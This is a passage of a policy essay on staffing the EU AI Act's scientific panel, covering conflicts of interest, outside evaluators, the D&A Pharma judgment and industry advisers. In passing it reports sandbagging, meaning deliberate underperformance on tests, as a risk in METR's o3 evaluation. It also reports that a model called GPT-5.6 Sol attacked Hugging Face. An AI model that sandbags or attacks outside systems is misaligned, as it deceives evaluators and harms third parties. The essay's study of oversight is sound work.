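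Past testing experience is not enough either. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers in five applied fields, examines how weak elicitation affects published claims about what models can do. It cites work by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, showing that on certain tasks differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. A professor who has only run older models on default settings would count as an outside evaluator but could badly misjudge a current model. Zenner's argument therefore works best for people who have tested recent models and put serious effort into elicitation.

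### What outside testers have found

The AI Security Institute's work on token limits is one of the larger recent examples of outsiders finding something that ordinary tests miss. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity, varying how much computing power the models could use while working. Many published evaluations use a single restrictive limit, so a low score may reflect the limit instead of the model's ability.

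The AI Security Institute found that larger token budgets improved performance on software tasks and raised it by about 22% on mathematical and academic questions. Some cyber tasks needed up to 50 million tokens, and the latest models did better still with more than 100 million. In July 2026 the Institute warned developers and policymakers that tests with smaller budgets could lead them to underestimate what models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

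In an account of its cyber results, the AI Security Institute cautioned that it could not say precisely how much of the performance came from the scaffold and how much from the model. The work does show that a test that follows common practice could mislead a panel. It does not show that any particular developer missed or hid a capability, because developers may use larger budgets in private.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed risks inside AI companies and found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work there, a fact that a test of a single model would not reveal. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. A company may use a model extensively before releasing it, and mistakes or misbehaviour in that period could affect the company's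 own systems.

Outside testers can miss things too. METR warned that its 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (quoted in Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*). METR had too little access to rule out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

### Evaluators reviewing their own work

An evaluator on the panel may have to judge a report that their employer wrote. At least four members come from organisations that test models or look for their weaknesses. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* listed Michael Chen at METR and Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research. The other two are Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI.

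The problem could already have come up. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 26 June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR did in partnership with OpenAI. About a month later, OpenAI confirmed that Sol was one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face. The panel contributed questions about that incident, and any METR employee who helped write them would have been asking about a model METR had assessed. The European Commission's account does not name the members who wrote the questions, so Chen may not have helped write them.

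The rules cover this only in general terms. The European Commission has to consider possible conflicts of interest when it assigns panel tasks. A more specific rule, which can take a member off a task, applies to members who test models for the Commission, but it does not mention tests that a member's employer carried out with a provider.

Members may also have to judge methods that they invented. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, addresses a question that the panel also advises on and that helps decide which models fall into the Act's strictest category. If the AI Office asked the panel to assess this proposal, Hobbhahn would know its weaknesses better than most people but would also have a reason to defend it. He could answer his colleagues' questions and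 then leave while they reached a view, much as journals do not let researchers review their own papers.

This solution is harder to use if several testing organisations have worked on the same model, because the panel could lose most of its experienced testers at once. Evaluators may also favour the kinds of test that their own organisations offer, even when no single report is at stake. They already have some influence over the standards for their profession. The European Commission is developing a system for scoring the evaluators that providers engage, and in July 2026 experts from 19 organisations commented on its proposal, with suggestions on the criteria for financial and management independence. These are good reasons to draw evaluators from several organisations and to seat them beside people who do not test models for a living, but weaker reasons to exclude evaluators altogether.

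### Hiring evaluators for single tests

The Commission could also hire evaluators as needed without seating them on the panel. The AI Act's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf. To find them, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it publish a call for experts, keep a standing list of those who qualify, or use its ordinary procurement rules.

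Hired evaluators may see far more than panel members do. The Commission can require the provider to give them the same access as its own employees, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

Hiring evaluators also makes conflicts of interest easier to contain, because the Commission can choose a different evaluator for each provider. It must consider an evaluator's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and evaluators must declare their interests. Uuk had criticised the draft regulation for not requiring this declaration. The provider may raise reasoned concerns about the choice of evaluator.

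However, the Commission hires an evaluator only after deciding that a model needs evaluation. Under Article 92, it can order an evaluation either because it lacks the information to judge whether a provider complies with the Act or in order to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert from the panel. In the invented example, the provider reports a score below its limit, which gives the Commission no obvious reason to investigate. A panel member who recognised the weak elicitation could question the result and begin preparing an alert, whereas an evaluator on a standing list would probably never see the report.

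The AI Office's own staff could also spot the problem, so the case for seating outside evaluators depends partly on whom the Office recruits. Its evaluation unit had only 36 people in July 2026. If the unit grows and hires more experienced testers, the panel will have less need for outside evaluators.

The two options also overlap, because the Commission can appoint panel members to run evaluations without a further call. This saves time but gives members a new incentive to argue for an alert, since they could then receive the testing assignment that follows. The Commission could avoid this by choosing an evaluator who had no part in preparing the alert.

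### Discrimination, work and other present harms

People who test the most advanced models often concentrate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A panel that relied on them might pay less attention to discrimination, the effects of AI on workers and other harms that people already face. Zenner's preference for having as many specialists in advanced AI as possible would make this more likely.

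The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so the panel must consider these subjects. The European Commission's call lists discrimination and fairness in one of its eight areas of expertise, and fundamental rights in two. It mentions economic impact analysis but not labour. Applicants needed expertise in only one area, so the call did not guarantee that anyone on the panel would know about discrimination. The members do include the law professors Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard and the ethicist Judith Simon.

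Outside evaluation also covers more than extreme risks. The AI Security Institute tests whether models can manipulate people's beliefs and whether their advice is safe. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy says third-party evaluation is crucial because of risks that include biased decisions and sexual images made without consent.

But the skills do not transfer completely. To test for discrimination, an evaluator might give a model thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare its ratings. The test measures how the model usually treats people, so it needs a large sample and realistic applications. An expert in elicitation, who is used to looking for the most a model can do, may have little experience designing such a test or deciding which differences in treatment are unlawful.

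The advisory forum brings in some of this knowledge through its civil society members. The panel's chair and vice-chair took part in the forum's November 2026 meeting, according to Uuk. But the forum cannot issue a qualified alert. If a model discriminated against job applicants across Europe, the forum's members would have to persuade the panel or the AI Office to act.

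## The case for excluding everyone with industry ties

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted the Commission to keep anyone with a conflict of interest off the scientific panel, however much they knew about AI. In ICCL's 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years setting up think tanks and capturing academia to influence regulators indirectly. They wrote that this would make it impossible for the Commission to "actively manage" conflicts on the panel.

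The quoted words come from Article 68 of the AI Act, which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest". The letter quotes only half of that phrase. The full wording gives some support to both sides. Excluding people with industry ties is one way to prevent conflicts, but a duty to manage conflicts makes little sense if nobody on the panel can have any.

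ICCL did not expect a shortage of candidates, because the Commission and the member states fund "the best academics in their fields". If the Commission did run short, ICCL suggested in the letter that it consider experts with conflicts for the advisory forum instead. ICCL followed the letter in November 2024 with its proposal to automatically bar experts who declared conflicts. The Commission did not adopt the proposal.

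### Michaels's argument

ICCL's letter quotes the epidemiologist David Michaels, who ran OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, from 2009 to 2017: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The letter attributes the words to his 2008 book, *Doubt Is Their Product*.

Michaels's views grew out of his work on toxic substances. From 1998 to 2001 he was responsible for health and safety in the American nuclear weapons complex, where hundreds of workers had developed lung disease from beryllium, a light metal. *Manufactured Uncertainty* (Michaels, 2006) recounts that two men had settled on the exposure limit in the back of a taxi in 1948. When the government proposed a stricter limit, the beryllium industry's consultants called for more research into matters such as particle size and skin contact. Michaels's department cut the limit to a tenth anyway. OSHA, which protects workers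 in private companies, dropped its own plan for a stricter limit after a change of government, and in 2002 asked for more data on the questions the industry had raised.

An AI company could benefit from the same tactic. A panel member who wants more tests before voting for a qualified alert may be careful or may be protecting a company, and colleagues cannot easily tell which.

Michaels did not think that biased experts were usually lying. He gave the example of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In one trial, people who took it for more than 18 months had five times the heart attack risk of people taking another painkiller, naproxen. Either Vioxx raised the risk by 400% or naproxen cut it by 80%, which would have been an astounding benefit. Merck played down the danger, and a later trial against a placebo showed that Vioxx caused heart attacks. Michaels doubted that Merck's scientists had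 knowingly promoted a deadly drug, and thought it more likely that loyalty to the product and their employer had impaired their judgement.

Experts cannot correct for a bias they do not notice. Disclosure warns others to be sceptical, but Michaels (2021), in *Testimony of Professor David Michaels*, told Congress that this was not enough because a conflict of interest shapes the research itself. He wanted manufacturers to pay for research into the risks of their products without controlling it. In the Center for American Progress' *Interview with David Michaels on Doubt Is Their Product*, he also called for strict rules to keep scientists with financial conflicts off government advisory panels. Companies could still do their own studies, but people with no financial interest would interpret the results. He argued that the government could afford to hire such people, given the billions of dollars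 at stake in drug regulation.

Part of his evidence concerns bisphenol A, a chemical used in food cans. Of 104 government-funded studies of low doses, 94 reported harm, while none of the 11 studies funded by chemical companies did. These figures are about people who produce studies, whereas panel members mostly judge other people's. In a case closer to a panel's work, a plastics trade association hired a Harvard centre to review the bisphenol A research, and the centre found no consistent evidence of low-dose effects. Critics complained that it had examined only 19 of the 47 studies available at the time.

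Michaels's worst examples involve consultants who defended products for a living. He accepted that most scientists who work for industry are honest, and the ban he proposed covered financial conflicts. His cases are therefore good evidence against seating a provider's paid consultant on the panel, but much weaker evidence against seating a professor who interned at Google four years ago and kept no shares.

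Schachtman, a lawyer, accuses Michaels in the blog post *Manufacturing Consent* of alleging conflicts of interest selectively. He argues that campaigners like Michaels ignore the conflicts of scientists who support lawsuits or public interest groups. The same objection applies to a panel that bars people with ties to companies but admits people with ties to campaign groups.

One reply is to treat money and opinions differently. A document published by the House Science Committee Democrats argues that regulators should eliminate financial conflicts but manage intellectual or ideological bias by appointing people with a range of views. This distinction works for shares and consultancy fees. It is harder to apply to someone whose salary comes from a group that campaigns against AI companies, because that person's job may depend on holding a particular view.

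### The D&A Pharma judgment

ICCL also warned that AI companies would successfully challenge decisions if the panel were not objectively impartial, citing the Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024).

D & A Pharma, a French company, applied in 2018 for permission to sell Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave an unfavourable opinion. The company asked for a re-examination, and the committee consulted a group of outside experts before reaching the same view. The European Commission refused the application in July 2020.

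D & A Pharma objected to two of the experts. One was the principal investigator in a European trial of AD 04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence. The other was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in 2022, partly because D & A Pharma could not point to anything either expert had said or done that showed bias.

The Court of Justice, which hears appeals from the General Court, held that the company did not have to. The right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes objective impartiality, which requires an EU body to "offer sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt as to any bias", whatever the individual expert did.

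The Court of Justice of the European Union drew several consequences from this:

- An applicant does not need evidence of a biased remark, which would be hard to get because the experts meet in confidence.
- A joint opinion does not cure the problem, because the member with the conflict may have influenced the others.
- The rule covers ordinary members as well as those who lead the group.
- An expert running a trial of a rival drug cannot take part in the discussion and miss only the final deliberations and vote.

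However, the Court did not require experts to have no ties. It accepted that the agency could relax the requirement to some extent to obtain the best scientific advice, provided that its restrictions matched the importance of each interest. But the agency could not impose only weak restrictions "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available".

The Court annulled the Commission's refusal because the agency had not followed its own published guidelines. In them, the agency had committed to consulting its standing group for the relevant field if an applicant asked in good time and gave reasons. D & A Pharma had asked for the psychiatry group, but the agency convened a temporary group instead. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the experts' ties would also have been enough to annul the refusal.

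ICCL therefore overstated the outcome when it cited the case as a successful challenge based on impartiality. Its reading is understandable, since the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), puts the conflict of interest first. The underlying warning is also sound. Another company could win on a conflict of interest alone, because the judgment states that one expert's conflict "substantially vitiates the procedure".

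Three days before the judgment, the agency's neurology group met to advise on Leqembi, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* reports that the agency annulled the group's advice because of the ruling, and that this delayed a decision on the drug.

### From drug experts to the AI panel

The Commission could not avoid this reasoning just because the scientific panel only advises. The experts in D & A Pharma also only advised. They reported to a committee that prepared the agency's opinion, and the Commission made the decision. The Court looked at the experts' influence, which it called "potentially decisive".

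A qualified alert could have a similar influence if the Commission relied on it to designate a model as having systemic risk. Suppose 33 members vote for an alert about one provider's model, and one of them is a paid consultant to a competitor. On the Court's reasoning, the provider would not have to prove that the consultant had said anything unfair, and the Commission could not simply reply that the alert would have passed with 32 votes.

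The provider's case would be weaker if the AI Office had run its own evaluation before acting, because the decision would then rest on more than the panel's view. Advice on testing methods is even less open to challenge, because it affects every provider and does not lead directly to a decision against any of them.

The judgment does not require a ban on everyone with ties. It could be enough for the consultant to stay out of both the discussion and the vote. But recusal is harder to arrange for AI than for medicines. An expert with an interest in a drug for alcohol dependence can stand aside from that subject and still work on cancer or asthma. General-purpose models compete with one another across many uses, so a consultant to one provider may have an interest in nearly every model the panel examines. Appointing someone who had to stand aside each time would have little point. This is a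 stronger legal argument for exclusion than the one ICCL made, although it covers only current interests like those in the case.

A possible counterargument is that the medicines agency's policy at the time treated rival products as a special problem only when there were one or two, on the theory that wider competition reduces an expert's interest. The Court did not decide whether that policy was too lenient.

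Litigation would also do little about the bias that most worries ICCL. A provider might sue over a panel member who works for its competitor, but it has no reason to complain about one who is too lenient towards it. Campaigners could complain to the European Ombudsman, as four organisations did over the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, but the Ombudsman cannot annul a decision.

### How far "any tie" reaches

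In its letter, ICCL asks the Commission to avoid "any appearance of conflict of interest". Neither the letter nor the submission states how many years a past job should count as a conflict, or whether a company's grant to a university creates one for every professor there. The complaint about captured academia suggests that ICCL would count at least some indirect funding.

An automatic bar on experts with any declared interest would exclude a researcher whose mother worked for a provider. If the bar covered only conflicts of interest, someone would first have to decide which interests were conflicts, and Commission staff would regain much of the discretion that ICCL wanted to remove.

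An earlier medicines case shows the danger of defining industry ties too broadly. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the assessment* (2023) summarises its judgment in Pharma Mar, which concerned a bone marrow cancer drug. The Commission had refused to authorise the drug, and the General Court annulled that refusal because two of the experts worked for a university hospital. The hospital controlled a cell therapy centre that met the agency's definition of a pharmaceutical company, so the General Court treated the whole hospital as one. The Court of Justice overturned this ruling and warned that excluding all of a hospital's experts on such grounds could create a shortage of people with detailed medical knowledge.

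The ruling interprets the medicines agency's rules, so it does not bind the AI panel directly. But it suggests that the Commission should hesitate to treat a law professor as an AI company's employee just because computer scientists at the same university have released a model. The ruling does not protect a professor who personally consults for a provider.

Other supporters of strict rules have been more specific about which ties count as conflicts. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American campaign group, studied expert panels at the US National Academy of Sciences and defined a direct conflict as a financial tie to a relevant company or industry within the previous five years. UCSF PRHE (2025), a university programme on health and the environment, also limited its demand to financial conflicts when it asked the US Environmental Protection Agency to keep its panels free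 of them.

The European Medicines Agency rewrote its own policy after the two judgments. The European Medicines Agency's *Revision of EMA Policy 0044* (2025) sets out rules that took effect in May 2025:

| Tie to a drug company | Consequence for the expert |
|---|---|
| Current job | No role in the agency's work |
| Current shares or other financial interest | No role in the agency's work |
| Job that ended within the past three years | No work on that company's products |
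| Close relative with a direct interest | No work on that company's products |
| Company grant to the expert's institution | Committee members cannot lead work on that company's products |

These rules are a useful test of ICCL's position. They show that a regulator can ban shareholdings outright, which the Commission chose not to do for the AI panel. But the agency, which depends on specialists, stopped short of a complete ban on industry ties, even after losing in court. It treats a grant to an institution much more leniently than a personal financial interest.

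### Whether enough experts would remain

ICCL's letter gives conflicting accounts of how easy it is to find impartial experts. It quotes Jonathan Kanter, then a senior official in the US Justice Department, who said that in many fields it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". In the next paragraph, it tells the Commission that impartial academics will not be difficult to find. Both could be true if European academics depend less on companies than academics elsewhere do, but the letter gives no figures to show this.

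Regulators and companies often want the same people. McComas, Tuite and Sherman (2005) call this the "shared pool" dilemma in *Conflicted scientists*. The AI panel's pool was small even before anyone considered candidates' grants or shares. According to the European Commission, applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and the nationality rule limited the choice further.

The European Commission received about four applications for each seat on the advisory forum. At the same rate, the 60-seat panel would have had about 240 applicants. The Commission could then have filled every seat without conflicts if a quarter of the applicants were qualified, had no industry ties, and together had the right mix of nationalities and specialisms. The real number of applicants may have been quite different, because the forum was open to company representatives and the panel was not.

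Experience in other fields is mixed. The Scientist's *Conflicts of interest at Federal agencies* reports that CSPI found direct financial ties among nearly one in five scientists on the American panels it sampled. About four in five had none by that measure, which suggests that panels can fill most seats without accepting such ties. But some of those with ties may be hard to replace. LexisNexis' *CJEU annuls Commission refusal of conditional marketing authorisation* (2024) predicts difficulties after the D & A Pharma judgment for rare diseases, where most of the few qualified experts also work for drug companies.

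The AI panel members' declarations are a better test. If nearly all the members declared no support from a provider, ICCL was probably right that enough qualified people have no ties. If many declared some support, that would be weaker evidence against ICCL, since the Commission may have passed over qualified people without ties.

Strict rules can also remove people whose experience is valuable for reasons other than technical skill. EFA (2025), a European federation of patients' associations, warned that the medicines agency's new policy could exclude patient representatives who had advised companies on patients' needs. The AI panel might similarly lose testers who rely on a provider for access to unreleased models.

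Supporters of exclusion deny that the best experts usually have industry ties. Prescrire, an independent French medical journal, criticised the medicines agency for treating expertise and impartiality as competing needs, and called it a "myth" that competing interests prove a person's expertise. This is a fair point about reputation, since a fee shows only that a company wanted the person's help. The argument is less convincing for knowledge that people can get only inside a company, such as how its staff decide that a model is safe to release.

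For such cases, supporters can point to two exceptions that fall short of ordinary membership. American law lets the National Academy of Sciences appoint someone with a direct conflict if their expertise is essential and unavailable elsewhere, according to CSPI. The medicines agency can call people with conflicts as "expert witnesses", who supply information without joining the group. The Lown Institute's *How bad science sows doubt* reports that Michaels recommends a similar approach, the World Health Organization's policy of not letting scientists with conflicts write reports or vote on a panel's conclusions.

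At the AI panel's hearings, an engineer from a provider could likewise explain how the company tests its models, then leave before members discussed what to do. But a witness mainly answers the questions members ask. If nobody on the panel knew that a low token limit could hide a model's abilities, members might not think to ask about it, and the engineer would have little reason to bring it up.

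## The case for accepting ties and balancing the panel

Zenner wanted seats for outside evaluators but did not require every member to be free of industry ties. He wrote that the best people in AI often have "touchpoints with industry", such as research grants, red-teaming contracts and policy work. He thought these ties were acceptable if a "decent number" of members had none and the panel was impartial as a group.

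On this view, the Commission should judge the panel as a whole, whereas ICCL would judge each applicant separately. A professor whose laboratory has a grant from Google could join, because enough colleagues without such grants could outvote a biased member. The Commission's call for applications is stricter about contracts. Its ban on them would exclude a freelance red-teamer working for Anthropic, whoever else was on the panel.

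Zenner did not say how many members without ties would be enough, and he gave no figures for how common ties are among leading researchers. He did report that the call attracted hundreds of applicants, so the Commission had some room to choose people without ties. But that total does not show how many applicants had the right skills.

### Fifteen tied members out of sixty

Suppose that 15 of the panel's 60 members have industry ties, and bias leads all 15 to oppose a qualified alert about a new model. The other 45 members could still outvote them, but an alert needs 31 votes, so 69% of the untied members would have to support it. On a panel where nobody has a tie, 52% of the members would be enough.

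The difference matters when opinion is divided. If 60% of untied members support the alert, a panel with no tied members passes it with 36 votes. On the panel with 15 tied members, the same share of untied members gives it only 27 votes, and it fails. If 80% of the untied members support it, it gets 36 votes and passes. The tied members cannot pass an alert against a competitor by themselves, because they would need 16 more votes.

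Ties have more effect on the small teams that draft opinions. If the Commission picked a rapporteur and two contributors at random, the chance that none had a tie would be 45/60 × 44/59 × 43/58, or about 41%, so about 59% of such teams would include at least one tied member. The table shows both calculations for other numbers of tied members.

| Tied members, all opposing an alert | Share of untied members who must support it | Chance that a random team of three includes a tied member |
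|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 0% |
| 6 | 57% | 28% |
| 15 | 69% | 59% |
| 24 | 86% | 79% |
| 30 | The alert cannot pass | 88% |

These figures are pessimistic because they are based on all tied members voting the same way. If the 15 tied members were split evenly among three competing companies, perhaps only five would oppose an alert about one company's model. The alert would then need votes from 56% of the other 55 members. But competing companies can still share an interest in lighter rules. An opinion recommending longer and more expensive tests would cost all three money.

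The Commission also has to consider conflicts of interest rather than pick teams at random, so it could choose all three people from the 45 members without ties. This is harder on a specialised subject. Suppose only eight members know enough about tests of hacking ability to draft an opinion on them, and five of the eight have ties. Of the 56 possible teams of three, only one has no tied member. The 45 untied members make the panel look balanced, but only three of them could help with this task. Zenner's condition would have to hold within each specialism as well as across the panel.

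Tied members could stand aside from the vote, but this would not make an alert easier to pass. If all 15 stood aside, an alert would still need 31 votes from the remaining 45 members. Standing aside does keep tied members from influencing the discussion, and that influence may matter more than their votes. The Court of Justice was concerned about this kind of influence in the D & A Pharma case.

A balanced panel is therefore good protection when the evidence is clear and members can examine it themselves. It is much weaker protection when the vote is close, or when only three members have read a company's documents and most of the others rely on their report.

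### The case for seating company staff

A stronger version of the argument is that company employees should advise directly, because the decisive knowledge is inside the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments supports part of this. It says that internal teams have deep knowledge of their companies' systems and how they were developed, and that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. It also says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

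According to the Forum, an outside assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, to repeat a developer's test. Assessors often struggle to get these. Documents about a safeguard show how the company designed it, which may differ from how it works in practice. An employee who ran the test or maintains the safeguard could explain the difference.

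The Forum makes these points to explain how companies should work with outside assessors, and it does not ask for seats on regulators' panels. Its points support a case for seats only if a panel needs this knowledge among its own members. That is difficult to show, because employees usually owe their employer confidentiality. An engineer on the panel could not tell the other members about an unpublished test unless the company agreed. If the company did agree, it could instead send the engineer to a hearing or hand over the results.

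Outsiders also know less because companies show them less. The Forum recommends giving assessors only "the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. There are good security reasons for this, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. But it means some of the companies' advantage in knowledge depends on their own decisions about access. The Commission can reduce that advantage by ordering an evaluation with employee-level access.

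The companies themselves need help on some subjects. The Forum says that providers may lack data or expertise in highly specialised or classified areas, and that biosecurity specialists can spot risks that AI researchers miss. Company staff probably know most about how their employer built and tested a model, but they may know much less about what a terrorist or a hostile government could do with it.

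### Company leaders on American advisory bodies

The US Department of Homeland Security set up a mixed board in 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and transport. Thirteen of the 22 founding members were company chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Three held public office, among them the governor of Maryland. The other six came from academia and non-profit organisations, and included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence.

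The board included critics of the industry, but company leaders had 59% of the seats, enough to outvote the other members if they agreed among themselves. Their majority mattered less than it would on the EU's panel, because the board had no role in enforcing rules against its members' companies. In November 2024 the department published voluntary recommendations for AI in critical infrastructure, which it had developed with the board.

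The board lost its members two months later, when acting secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. Pandagle's *DHS Director Puts a Stop on All Advisory Committee Membership* lists the AI board among the affected committees and reports that members could reapply.

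Huffman's order also removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks and was closer in function to the EU's panel. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that the board had included FBI officials alongside a Google vice-president and an executive of the security company SentinelOne. The board had been reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against internet providers. An anonymous source quoted in Kowatek's *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs* called that review "dead". A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) objected that the department had dismissed members without qualified replacements ready.

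The department did not give conflicts of interest as its reason, so the dismissals are poor evidence on whether mixing company leaders with critics produces good advice. They do show how easily a government can undo a panel's balance when it chooses the members. The European Commission would find this harder, because the AI Act requires a scientific panel.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) draws even more heavily on industry. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) names its first 13 members, including Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, became co-chair with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

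Only one of the 13, the physicist John Martinis, is a university scientist, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists. The other seven came from companies, but five were heads of research or chief technology officers. Most of the new industry members are current or former chief executives. Inside knowledge is a much stronger reason to seat a head of research than a chief executive, who is less likely to know the details of a test and more likely to own many shares.

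R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026) concludes that the council's first 13 members all have a financial interest in the growth of AI, and estimates the combined wealth of the richest five at $874 billion. The council can have up to 24 members, so these 13 would still have a majority even if the president gave every remaining seat to people with no stake in AI.

Sacks had ties of his own. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he had sold holdings in companies such as Amazon and Meta, but that he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with links to AI. The White House had granted him ethics waivers, which allow officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest. Kathleen Clark, a legal scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" because they lacked rigorous analysis.

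The council's defenders could reply that it has a different job from a regulator's panel. Taylor quotes Sacks as saying the council will recommend policies to help America lead in AI, a subject investors and chief executives know a lot about. In this respect the council resembles the EU's advisory forum, but its first appointments lacked the forum's balance between commercial and non-commercial members.

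### Jim Hagemann Snabe and the limits of balance

A government cannot balance interests if it appoints only one person. The European Commission faced this problem when it appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI on 3 June 2026, two days after it announced the scientific panel.

The European Commission defended his appointment with a version of the argument from inside knowledge. According to its *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, his expertise was "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission". His unpaid post runs until 31 March 2027. He advises on subjects including data centres, computer chips and large language models, and will write a report with recommendations.

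A week later, four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), goes through his posts and investments one by one. The table compares their objections with the Commission's announcement.

| Snabe's interest | The groups' objection | The Commission's position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of Siemens | Siemens lobbied to take AI in particular industrial sectors out of the AI Act | He keeps the post |
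| Google Cloud advisory board | A recent role may still influence him | Membership suspended |
| C3.ai, an AI software company | He owns shares worth over $4 million | Board role suspended, shares not mentioned |
| Bloom Energy board | The company sells on-site power for data centres | Not mentioned |
| Temasek board | The fund invests in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba | Not mentioned |

Suspending a board membership stops someone from attending meetings, but they can keep their shares. If Snabe recommended subsidies for industrial AI software and C3.ai's share price rose, he would gain whether or not he sat on its board. The medicines agency's current rules would not allow an expert to hold this kind of interest, though it does not show that his advice is biased.

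The Commission said it had assessed his activities before the appointment and found no conflict of interest. He would limit the number of Siemens board meetings he attended, according to Cuomo (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) reports that the Commission also announced safeguards for when he leaves the post and may return to industry.

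Kim van Sparrentak, the member of the European Parliament who led the Greens' work on the AI Act, complained to Haeck that Siemens had fought AI rules for itself and would now help decide how Europe adopts AI. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that forty-one centre-left members asked the Commission to publish the envoy's declaration of interests and its full assessment. They argued that one large company's interests could not represent those of start-ups, workers and consumers.

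Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered that the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that the adviser was "there for the other side", by which he apparently meant innovation. That is an odd defence of an adviser the Commission also presents as impartial, though it reasonably describes someone who represents an interest. Siemens sells AI systems, so the company's chair could hardly have joined the scientific panel under the Commission's own rules.

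*EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* (Borak, 2026) reports that in August the Commission refused to release documents from its assessment, citing privacy. Outsiders therefore cannot check why it considered the Siemens post acceptable. *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (MLex, 2026) reports that the campaign groups had still received no answer by 10 September, when the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's silence. By November the Ombudsman also had a case on whether the Commission had followed the EU's staff regulations and its own rules on special advisers.

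The Commission had faced a similar dispute before. Bertuzzi recalls that in 2015 the Ombudsman found the Commission had failed to address concerns about conflicts of interest when it appointed the German politician Edmund Stoiber as a special adviser.

### Hearing company experts without giving them a vote

A regulator can get much of what company staff know by calling them as witnesses. In the invented example, the Commission could give all 60 seats to people without ties and invite the 15 people with ties to hearings. An alert would then need the support of 52% of the members without ties, because witnesses do not count towards the total. The 15 also could not take part in drafting.

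If a provider claims that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, members could use the Frontier Model Forum's report to question the engineer who ran the tests. They could ask which version of the model the engineer tested, how its answers were scored and whether the tests covered more than one type of user. The Forum says that reviews of such claims work best when reviewers and developers go back and forth. The panel might therefore send written questions, hold the hearing, and then invite the engineer back after an outside evaluator has studied the answers.

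A company might decline the invitation, or send a lobbyist who has never seen the test. It might also not want to discuss unreleased models in front of 60 people, especially if some had links to its competitors. The panel could hold part of the hearing in private with only the rapporteur and contributors, but the other members would then depend on their account again. A fluent witness can also mislead people who know less about the subject, though hearing an independent tester of the same model on the same day would help.

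Witnesses are most useful to a panel that already includes people who can question them. Outside evaluators can do this, and so can former OpenAI employees such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who know how at least one company worked from the inside. That knowledge becomes less reliable as companies change their methods.

Giving a company employee a seat would not fully solve the problem of questions nobody thinks to ask, because the employee would have little more reason than a witness to volunteer a fault in the company's own model. A seat would help more when the panel discusses general testing methods or another company's model, though in the second case the employee may be criticising a competitor.

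## Do industry ties change expert advice?

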